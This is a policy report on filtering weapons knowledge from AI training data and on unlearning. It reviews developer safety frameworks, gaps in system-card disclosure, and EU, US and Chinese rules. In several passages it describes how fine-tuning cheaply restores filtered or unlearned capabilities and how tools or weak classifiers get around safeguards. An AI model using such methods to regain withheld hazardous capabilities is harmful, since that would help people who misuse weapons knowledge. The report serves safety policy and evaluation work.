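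However, Opus 5 kept nearly all of Mythos 5's ability to find flaws, which is what most programmers need. If withholding the training caused that pattern, it was a fairly good compromise for a model sold to the public. Vetted access has its own problem because somebody has to decide who qualifies. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may find it harder to qualify than a large bank, which can easily show that it has a security team. Governments can also intervene. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 because of US government concerns about foreign users, and restored them after the government lifted its restrictions.

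### OpenAI, Google and open-weight models

One company's restraint has a limited effect if its competitors' models have the same skill. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level puzzles, slightly more than Mythos Preview. It completed the simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview. gentic.news reports that AISI saw cyber capabilities emerging from general progress in AI. That matches what happened with Opus 5 and suggests that the pattern is not limited to Anthropic.

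There is less evidence on whether other developers have limited their models' cyber skills in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss filter targeted CBRN knowledge, and Google's description of its Gemma 3 filters is too general to show whether they covered attack code.

Developers who publish their weights can't use classifiers and vetting as Anthropic does. They can leave out targeted cyber training, and the published model will still lack it, but anyone who downloads the model can add that training. Hacking is also well suited to reinforcement learning, because a program can easily check whether an exploit works.

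Such training had only a small effect on gpt-oss, but Opus 5 shows how much hacking skill a model can gain when its general abilities improve. The same training could achieve much more on a stronger open-weight model. A developer planning to publish one should first do this training itself and base the release decision on how well the retrained model can carry out cyberattacks, since a capable attacker would use that version.

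## What safety frameworks and system cards say, and what they omit

Neither Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) nor Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists filtering training data or unlearning hazardous knowledge among its safeguards against misuse, although a safety framework is the obvious place for a developer to promise to do either before releasing a dangerous model. System cards sometimes mention a filter but often omit the figures that would show whether it worked.

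### Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons capable of catastrophic damage and use them. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. At both thresholds Anthropic plans to use classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security measures against theft. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page describes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that covers them, along with nuclear and radiological threats.

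Anthropic used to list the controls it would need at each future level of capability. It now considers such lists "overly rigid" and recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Filtering could support the argument about thieves, because they can remove a classifier but have to retrain the model to fill a gap in its knowledge. But Anthropic's policy doesn't require developers to consider filtering, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the recommended standard if its competitors don't.

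Anthropic has also committed to making a significant effort to match the results of a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's equivalent, at a similar or lower cost. This could make filtering more likely, but only if a competitor first measures what its filter achieves. No frontier developer has published such a measurement for a released language model.

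Google's April 2026 framework sets a CBRN threshold for models that help people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. A lower "tracked" level covers harm that is significant but less than severe, and cyberattacks have a separate threshold. Google lists safeguards it may use at these levels, including safety training after pretraining, monitoring, user verification and bug bounties. The list doesn't include filtering, but it is open-ended, so Google could add it.

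Timing is a bigger obstacle. Google writes that it may choose specific safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, by which time pretraining is over. But it also applies some safeguards during training and before a model reaches a threshold, so the framework allows an early filter but doesn't require one.

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capability, cyber capability and AI self-improvement, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU AI Act. The *Preparedness Framework* may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version in August.

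The table also includes two Chinese frameworks, which the next part describes. "Not checked" is not evidence that a framework omits either method.

| Framework | Filtering | Unlearning | Relevant threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Absent | Absent | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Absent from its list of examples | Absent from its list of examples | Added harm from CBRN weapons or cyberattacks |
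| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Not checked | Not checked | High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cyber |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework; OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, version 2.0 | Not checked | Not checked | Yellow and red lines for each kind of risk |
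| Concordia AI and Z.AI, open-weight framework | Recommended | Described as weak | None: filtering comes before training |

### The Chinese frameworks

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published version 2.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2026. Its red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. Later in 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published a companion for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original needed a companion because, for models in the yellow zone, it relies on checking who the users are, restricting the inputs and outputs of the developer's service, and overseeing deployment. A developer that publishes its weights loses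 all three controls.

Tse and colleagues therefore rely more on safeguards applied before release. They call filtering "one of the most durable defenses currently available", reasoning that a user can't reactivate a capability the model never learned. A user can still teach the model that capability, as the $50 fine-tuning run on the *Deep Ignorance* models showed, so "durable" means harder to undo than the alternatives. They also write that filtering didn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks, which is a fair summary of the studies but leaves out the effect on closely related subjects.

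Tse and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards for two reasons. Someone can give a filtered model the missing information through a search tool, and researchers don't yet know which training text produces which capabilities. Tse and colleagues are much more negative about unlearning, which they say tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it. In one study, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods.

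The framework sorts models into three zones: green for full release, yellow for restricted or staged release, and red for no release. Capability thresholds are lower for models planned for open release than for closed ones, and developers judge open models by what a well-resourced attacker could get from them after fine-tuning. The framework doesn't tie filtering to any zone, because developers have to decide on it before training. But Tse and colleagues ask developers to estimate in advance how much more dangerous a model would be without its safeguards, and this could inform the decision to filter.

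The framework is inconsistent about how much credit to give developers for filtering the training data. In the section on estimating the risk that remains after release, Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only safeguard that still applies once the weights are public. Filtering also still applies, because its effect is in the weights. A developer who followed that passage literally would leave filtering, the most durable safeguard, out of the estimate.

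Z.AI doesn't commit to filtering its own models in this document. The document's example from Z.AI is the staged release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Eight questions about a filtering claim

A reader can judge a statement about filtering in a system card by looking for answers to these questions:

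1. Scope: which fields did the filter target, and where did the developer draw the line between hazardous and harmless text?
2. Method: did it remove documents or tokens, using what kind of classifier, and how accurate was that classifier on which test sets?
3. Amount removed: what share of the text did the filter take out?
4. Later training data: did the filter also cover midtraining, post-training and synthetic text?
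5. Paired comparison: how did an otherwise identical unfiltered model score? A smaller pair is acceptable if the developer explains how it extrapolated.
6. Tests with tools: what could the filtered model do with a search engine or relevant documents?
7. Fine-tuning budget: how much text, compute and money did testers spend on restoring the knowledge, and did they use the removed documents?
8. Harm to legitimate use: how did the filter affect the subjects closest to the hazardous one?

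The next table applies them to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, using its sections on training, adversarial fine-tuning and biological tests.

| Question | What the card contains | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | CBRN, "especially" hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with no definition | Partly |
| Method | Reuse of GPT-4o's pretraining filters, with no account of their design or accuracy | Partly |
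| Amount removed | Only the size of the dataset, "trillions of tokens" | No |
| Later training data | Post-training on coding, maths, science and other problems, with no mention of a filter | No |
| Paired comparison | Comparisons with other models, none of them an unfiltered twin | No |
| Tests with tools | Biology tests with web browsing, some with a list of blocked sites | Yes, for the whole model |
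| Fine-tuning budget | A skilled attacker with "a large budget of compute", but no figure | Partly |
| Harm to legitimate use | Good health and science scores, with nothing to show the filter's effect on them | Partly |

The card gives a full assessment only of the model as a whole, which doesn't show what the filter contributed. This is partly because OpenAI wrote the card to support a release, and the danger of the finished model matters more for that purpose than the quality of one safeguard. OpenAI's accompanying research paper also gives more detail on the attack.

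Still, OpenAI could have supplied two of the three missing items in a sentence each, since it presumably knows what share of the text its filter removed and whether it ran the filter on the post-training data. Only the paired comparison would have required another training run.

Casper and colleagues found it hard to compare filters because model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much compute it spent on filtering. The compute figure helps distinguish a quick keyword search from a classifier run on every document.

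Missing details can mislead even specialists. Casper and colleagues cite the gpt-oss research as having found a filter ineffective, but the comparison in that research was about halving several biology datasets, not about the CBRN filter. Readers would be less likely to confuse the two measures if the card had described both and given their sizes.

### When a filter carries weight in a release decision

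A decision depends on a filter when the developer's argument would fail if the filter had removed nothing. OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss would still hold, because it rested on how the finished model performed after adversarial fine-tuning. The filter may have contributed to those results, but OpenAI didn't need to show that it had.

The outside review also focused on the fine-tuning tests. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations about these tests, and OpenAI acted on 11. None of the changes OpenAI describes involved measuring the filter.

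A filter matters much more when a developer argues that a model is safe to publish because it was not trained on certain data, as some developers of biological models have done. In that case, a regulator or customer should expect the developer to answer all eight questions.

Filtering can also affect a decision even if the developer's safety argument doesn't mention it. Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk. An effective filter could keep a model below the CBRN threshold, so the model would not need the safeguards that the threshold triggers. This is reasonable if the tests match how people will use the model. But if testers question the model without giving it documents or tools, a filtered model could pass and go on sale with weak monitoring, and users could then supply the knowledge it lacks. Google says it tries to test models with suitable supporting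 software and extra computing power, which reduces this danger.

Updates raise a similar problem. If a developer trains a new version of a filtered model on a batch of unfiltered biology papers, its general benchmark scores may barely change, just as they barely change when a filter removes such papers. Google uses general benchmarks, along with features such as the model's size and origin, to decide whether a new version needs full testing, though it may also run short tests for dangerous capabilities. Tse and colleagues propose a better rule for filtered models, which is to repeat the affected tests after any material change in the training data.

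### Why developers disclose so little

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The main reasons it gives for redacting parts of the report are legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Intellectual property includes details of training methods, which could cover almost any fact about a filter. In a 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it.

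Some details of a filter should stay secret. A keyword list would show attackers which organisms and techniques worry experts most. Publishing the classifier could be worse, because an attacker could run it over public papers to assemble a fine-tuning dataset, and good data is probably the hardest thing for an attacker to get. If the removed documents were published, the attacker wouldn't need to search for them.

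Developers can publish summary figures with less risk. A reader who learns that a filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents in a test still does not know which ones it misses. If the developer gives the amount removed as a percentage, competitors learn little about the size or sources of its training data. Keeping the gaps secret is even less useful for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and test it with questions.

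Developers may also have little to report. Without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, OpenAI could state how much text its filter removed but not how the filtering changed the model. Developers may not publish disappointing results, either. Jerry Wei said on X that Anthropic's narrow filters had relatively little effect, but he gave no figures.

### What they could publish anyway

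Researchers already publish most of the items on the checklist. *Deep Ignorance* reports the share of documents removed, the compute spent on filtering and the length of the attack. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published their classifiers' accuracy, the threshold they chose and the filter's effect on both harmful and harmless abilities. Anthropic has therefore disclosed far more about an experimental filter than about any filter it has used on Claude.

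A system card could cover the basics in a few lines. To give an example with invented figures, a developer might write that it filtered virology and toxin chemistry from the data for every training stage, that its classifier caught 93% of hazardous papers and 78% of hazardous web pages in tests, and that it removed 0.6% of all tokens. It could add that the filter lowered a smaller model's score on hazardous questions from 61% to 44%, and that fine-tuning on the removed text reversed the drop for $900. Readers could learn a great deal from this about how far to trust the filter, without giving attackers more than a rough idea of how much effort to expect.

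A developer can show more sensitive details to outside reviewers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, read a draft internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to indicate where their conclusions relied on nonpublic evidence. Reviewers of a filter could likewise inspect the keyword list and samples of the text that the classifier missed.

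Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, requests one, or when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. For a weapons filter on a model below that threshold, the policy would require such a review only if the Trust requested it.

Anthropic also promises to disclose the existence of every redaction, but no notice would appear if the company never wrote about the filter. If Anthropic describes a safeguard such as a filter in a Risk Report, its policy requires it either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes, so readers should be able to find out if it later weakened or dropped the filter.

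## What laws, codes and policy proposals ask for

The EU, California and New York do not require AI developers to filter weapons knowledge out of their training data or to make their models unlearn it. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code that helps them comply lists training-data filtering as one possible measure. China's official AI safety framework directly recommends leaving weapons data out of training, but it is only advice.

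Other rules could reveal a filter without requiring one, because they make developers describe how they processed their data.

| Instrument | What it contains on filtering or unlearning | Who it applies to | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Names neither; requires developers to reduce serious risks | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
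| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Names filtering as an example; omits unlearning | Developers that sign it | In use, voluntary | None of its own |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Requires records of filtering methods | Developers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source ones | Enforceable since August 2026 | As for Article 55 |
| California, SB 53 | Names neither; requires a published safety framework | Large frontier developers, with lighter duties for smaller ones | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
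| California, AB 2013 | Requires disclosure of data cleaning and its purpose | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | In force since January 2026 | None of its own |
| New York, RAISE Act | Names neither; requires a published safety framework | Large frontier developers | Due to take effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Require lawful training data; do not single out weapons knowledge | Services offered to the public in mainland China | In force since August 2023 | Penalties under other laws, and suspension of the service |
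| China, TC260 framework 1.0 | Recommends excluding weapons data | Nobody is bound | Succeeded by 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) | None |

### The EU's general duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models that can do many different tasks. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and assess and mitigate risks to public health, safety and security across the EU. They can choose how to do this, so they could comply without filtering anything if other safeguards reduced the risk enough.

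The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That threshold may miss some of the models for which filtering matters most. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which has a CBRN filter and public weights. If the chips ran at about a third of their top speed, the total was roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the threshold. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but the designation is not automatic.

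Developers can show they comply by following an approved code of practice. Those who don't follow one have to convince the Commission that their own approach is adequate. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

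### How the EU code treats filtering

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted, lists eight examples of safety mitigations in Measure 5.1, starting with "filtering and cleaning training data". It illustrates this with data that could give a model bad tendencies, such as written-out reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. That illustration concerns how a model behaves, whereas a weapons filter is meant to limit what the model knows.

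A CBRN filter still fits the wording, because "e.g." shows that the item after it is only an example. The code also requires every signatory to assess the risks of CBRN attacks and large-scale cyberattacks. But a developer could filter out misleading reasoning, leave in every virology protocol and truthfully report that it had used the first mitigation on the list.

Unlearning is not one of the eight examples listed. A developer could present it as "changing the model behaviour in the interests of safety", which is one of them, or as an emerging mitigation, which the list also allows.

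The same measure does require mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against fine-tuning or jailbreaks, taking into account how the developer will release the model. The code doesn't specify a number of training steps or a budget for the attack. A company that hosts its own model could reasonably be less concerned with attacks that require access to the weights. A company that publishes the weights would find it hard to justify relying on refusal training alone, because users can remove it so easily. This requirement is probably a stronger reason to filter an open-weight model's training data than the code's mention of filtering.

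It is less clear whether a filter counts as "sufficiently robust". A regulator could reject a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* because attacking it costs only about $50 a run, or accept it because it resists attack far longer than the alternatives. The code permits either reading, and the decision should depend on how dangerous the model would be if an attack restored the filtered knowledge.

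Developers have to filter data before there is a model to test, a problem that another part of the code partly solves. Signatories have to estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of risk, and describe in advance the mitigations they would need at that level. A developer that expects its next model to reach a dangerous level in biology therefore has a reason to consider filtering before pretraining. The code doesn't require it to choose filtering, though, and its estimate can easily be wrong.

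The code's opening recitals also encourage targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", while acknowledging that these take more work. This is an argument for careful filters over broad ones. A developer that removed most biology knowledge from a model could point to the lower risk, but would be going against this part of the code.

### What the EU could learn about a filter

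Signatories must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put a model on the market. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The report must describe every safety mitigation, explain how it meets the robustness requirement and state its limitations. Signatories can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. They must also keep a more detailed description of each mitigation for at least ten years and hand it over on request.

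The AI Office should therefore know if a developer has filtered for weapons knowledge, but the public might not. Developers have to publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The public could get a sentence as vague as those in current system cards, while the regulator gets several pages.

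The code requires less information about what the filter achieved. The more a signatory's safety argument depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the signatory must test it. A developer that claims a model is safe to publish because of its filter must therefore test the filter under attack. OpenAI based its argument for gpt-oss on the finished model's performance, so a similar argument under the code would require much less testing of the filter.

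Signatories also have to compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the model when testers draw out its full abilities. This comparison works well for refusal training or classifiers because the developer can switch them off, but nobody can switch off a pretraining filter. Outside evaluators are entitled to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, but an unfiltered version exists only if the developer has trained one, which the code does not require. The AI Office could therefore receive everything the code requires and still not know whether the filter had any effect.

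#### Technical records

*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act requires developers, including those that don't sign the code, to keep technical records on their training data, including "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", the number of data points and how they selected the data. The level of detail depends on the model's size and risk. Developers must give these records to the AI Office on request. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

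If a developer only removed duplicates, a record of that might satisfy this wording. Documentation under Annex XI can show whether a developer used a weapons filter, but the annex sets no standard for one.

#### The public summary

Developers also have to publish a summary of their training content, but it reveals little about CBRN filtering. In the European Commission's template, they report the amount of text after processing in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. This doesn't show how much text a filter removed. The AI Office can check that the developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular content was in the training data.

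The template's section on data processing requires developers to describe how they detected and removed illegal content, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. PYMNTS, a business news outlet, gives child sexual abuse and terrorist material as examples. Bomb-making instructions written for terrorists could also count as illegal content. A published paper on how a virus spreads is legal, so a developer that filters out virology papers could omit that filter from this section without breaking the rule.

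OpenAI's vague summary for GPT-6 Astra shows how little such a document can reveal about a filter.

### Enforcement so far

The duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining their developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information as another ground for a fine. A developer that did no filtering could therefore be in more trouble for telling the Commission that it had than for the lack of filtering itself.

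According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which could help with filters in particular because employees are among the few people who know whether a company used the filter it described.

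The Commission's publicly reported questions to OpenAI and Anthropic have been about other matters, namely recent safety incidents and reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations.

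### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with CBRN weapons. With each new frontier model, they also have to publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments. The law lets them choose which mitigations to use.

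SB 53 can still make filtering enforceable, because the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. A developer whose framework promised to filter virology protocols from all its training data could face a penalty if it stopped. This gives developers a reason to leave such promises out of their frameworks.

The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe the nature of the redaction and keep the full version for five years.

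SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model provides if people can find it in much the same form elsewhere. Filters mostly remove published text, so removing a single fact from a model may not count as reducing the risk that the law covers. Help with combining many papers or correcting a failed experiment is harder to find elsewhere, but nobody has measured well how filters affect that kind of help.

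AB 2013, a less prominent California law, is more likely to reveal that a developer filters its data. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose. An honest summary would presumably mention a CBRN filter. But the law covers image generators and small chatbots as well as frontier models, and it was not written with weapons in mind. It doesn't require developers to say how much text they removed, and a phrase like "to improve safety" might be enough to state the purpose.

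New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. As in California, a developer could choose filtering as one of its mitigations, and the law would mainly require it to be truthful about that choice.

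### China's advice on weapons data and its binding rules

TC260, the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity, has published the clearest official recommendation to filter weapons knowledge. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) advises developers to select training data strictly and exclude sensitive data from high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The recommendation concerns knowledge, unlike the EU code's illustration. The framework doesn't define "sensitive", so a developer could read the word as covering anything from secret weapon designs to ordinary virology. It also doesn't include a test of whether the exclusion worked.

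TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It kept the structure of the original, refined the categories of risk and added principles for grading them, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Version 2.0 also describes how extremists might get weapons knowledge from a model that has learned the underlying theory and can retrieve documents. This is a more realistic account of the danger, and excluding training data limits only what the model learns, not what it can retrieve.

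Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. A developer that cites the framework to support a filter should name the version and quote the passage, because each new edition can change or drop the recommendation. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 has also called for developers of open-source models to work more closely with open-source communities on disclosing risks and defining prohibited uses.

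China's binding rules on training data target problems other than hazardous knowledge. The 2023 Interim Measures require companies that offer generative AI to the public to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information where the law requires it. A 2024 TC260 technical document, which guided companies applying to register such services, rules out any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. It also requires reviewers to check at least 4,000 random items from the training data by hand, and at least 96% have to pass. The listed harms are mostly political subversion, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of individual rights.

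These tests appeal to regulators because they are easy to check, but they would be almost useless for weapons knowledge. Suppose one document in 10,000 is hazardous. That share is 1/500 of the 5% limit, and reviewers who read 4,000 random documents would most likely find none. A rule for weapons data would need a different kind of test.

Another TC260 standard, formally a recommended one, covers the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data and took effect on 1 November 2025. According to the entry on *China* by the monitoring service Digital Policy Alert, it requires timely alerts and action when a developer detects risks in the data. A company that already screens its data for political content could use much of the same system to screen for weapons content, but it would have to build a new classifier.

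### Guidance and scientific reports

Official guidance recommended filtering before most of these laws existed. Ahead of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK government published a set of possible safety practices that included checking training data and removing material likely to increase a model's dangerous capabilities. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published drafts of its guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1, in July 2024 and January 2025. Both the UK and NIST guidance are voluntary.

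Think tanks and government researchers have also considered these methods. Casper and colleagues compared four overviews of how to manage open-weight models, published in 2024 and 2025, one of them by AISI. All four discuss training data curation and tamper-resistant training or unlearning, but one leaves out testing whether a safeguard survives tampering. This is a serious omission in a policy proposal, because a developer could comply by using an unlearning method that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning would undo.

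The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cover filtering and unlearning but don't propose that governments require them. An update to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* stressed combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, which counts against a law that relies on filtering alone. A legislator could fairly cite the Singapore Consensus as evidence that experts consider the methods promising, but treating them as research priorities also implies that they still need work.

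The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues in its preliminary report that shared, standardized risk thresholds are urgently needed, according to Tse and colleagues. Regulators could test a model against such a threshold after fine-tuning, whether or not the developer had filtered its data, and developers would know in advance what a filter has to achieve.

### Restricting the most dangerous pathogen data

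Some researchers want to restrict access to the data itself, so that developers can't train on it without permission. This would help most with biological models, which the rules for frontier AI mostly don't cover. The 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. At about six operations per parameter per letter, that took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a fifth of the EU threshold and 2% of California's. Even above those thresholds, a model that only predicts DNA may not count as general-purpose.

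In early 2026, a group of biosecurity researchers proposed in *Science* that biological data be sorted into "Biosecurity Data Levels", modeled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data that links genetic changes to dangerous traits, such as how easily a virus spreads between people. Approved scientists could still use that data in a secure computing environment. No government has to adopt the proposal, and its effect would depend on whether funders, journals and databases in several countries adopted it together.

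Concentrating on new measurements makes sense. Viral genomes are already public, so withdrawing them now would inconvenience vaccine researchers and do little to stop someone who already has a copy. Measurements of what mutations do are scarcer and more expensive to produce, and Wei and colleagues needed only several thousand of them to improve Evo 2's predictions about viruses.

The burden would fall on public health researchers, especially during an outbreak, when laboratories need to share results in days. Small laboratories and those in poorer countries might also find it harder to get approval. Scientists already have to identify themselves and accept terms of use to download influenza and coronavirus sequences from the GISAID database. Registration alone would not stop an approved user from copying the data, however, so the strictest levels would need controls on where the data can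 go.

In the US, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a study of the security implications of training models on pathogen data that the government owns or funds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Why privacy deletion is a different duty

Lawyers and privacy researchers also use the word "unlearning", usually for removing a person's data from a trained model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and violations can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In a 2024 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities said regulators could order a company to erase unlawfully processed training data or the model itself.

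| | Privacy deletion | Removing hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A person's request or a regulator's order | The developer's assessment of risk |
| What has to go | Data about an identifiable person | A field of knowledge, whoever wrote it |
| Main test | Whether anyone can still extract that person's data | Whether the model can still help someone cause harm, including after retraining |
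| Source of the duty | Data protection law | No specific duty in the EU, California or New York |

A model could pass either test and fail the other. Erasing a virologist's home address might leave the model able to explain their most dangerous experiment, and a CBRN filter might remove the experiment but leave the address. A developer's statement that it "supports unlearning" to comply with the GDPR is therefore not evidence that it has removed weapons knowledge.

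Regulators have sometimes avoided the technical difficulty of unlearning by requiring a company to delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the facial recognition models it had built with its users' photos. This remedy is feasible for one company's facial recognition software, but it would be extremely expensive for a frontier language model, and it could not be completed if thousands of people had already downloaded the model's weights.

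## Whether regulators could require filtering and check it

A regulator could write two kinds of rule about hazardous knowledge. A method rule prescribes a step, such as removing detailed virology protocols from all training data. An outcome rule sets a result and lets the developer choose the method. It might require a model to score below 40% on a set of weapons-related questions, even after someone has spent $10,000 on fine-tuning it. Outcome rules are easier to check because the regulator can test the finished model. But filtering is so cheap to undo that a demanding outcome rule could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of capable models.

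| | Method rule | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must define | Which text is hazardous and how much a filter may miss | The tests, the attack, its budget and the pass mark |
| Main cost to developers | Lost scientific ability; the filtering itself is cheap | Fine-tuning tests for each release, and a model they can't publish if it fails |
| How developers could game it | Use a weak classifier, or add unfiltered text later | Build defences against the expected tests and attacks |
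| How it becomes outdated | Hazardous text appears in new forms, such as synthetic data | Attackers find better methods |
| Fit to open-weight models | Good, but developers must act before pretraining | Good, and anyone can repeat the test |
| Fit to closed models | Poor if other safeguards already work well | Good if the test covers the whole service, including its classifiers |

### Where each kind of rule runs into trouble

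If a law only required developers to filter out CBRN text, a short list of banned words might satisfy it. To prevent this, the regulator could set a minimum recall on labelled documents that it holds itself. But classifiers that do well on test documents can fail on real pretraining data, as Anthropic found in its 2025 experiment, so a developer could comply with a rule about filtering methods and still produce a dangerous model.

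Mistakes in a method rule would also take a long time to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Meanwhile, the rule would require filtering even for models too weak to help anyone build a weapon, which would satisfy an outcome rule without it.

An outcome rule needs a precise test, and researchers have not agreed on one. Casper and colleagues report that results depend heavily on the attacker's settings, and that some studies measure the attack in tokens, others in training steps, compute or effort. A limit of 1,000 training steps would become outdated as soon as someone found a faster attack. A budget in dollars would last longer, because as computing gets cheaper, the same sum buys both a stronger attack and a stronger test.

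Choosing the budget is the hardest part. For models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, a few dollars of fine-tuning can undo unlearning, while the filtered models resisted a run costing about $50, at least on that study's own tests. A $20 budget would therefore separate the two methods, but it is too low for assessing weapons risks because a hobbyist could easily exceed it. With $1 million and good data, an attacker could probably restore whatever the filter removed, so filtering would make little difference to the result. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether developers can make models resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse.

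A regulator who sets a high budget in effect bans publishing the weights of any model above a certain level of ability. That may be the right decision for a sufficiently dangerous model, but legislators should make it openly instead of leaving it to whoever writes the test protocol.

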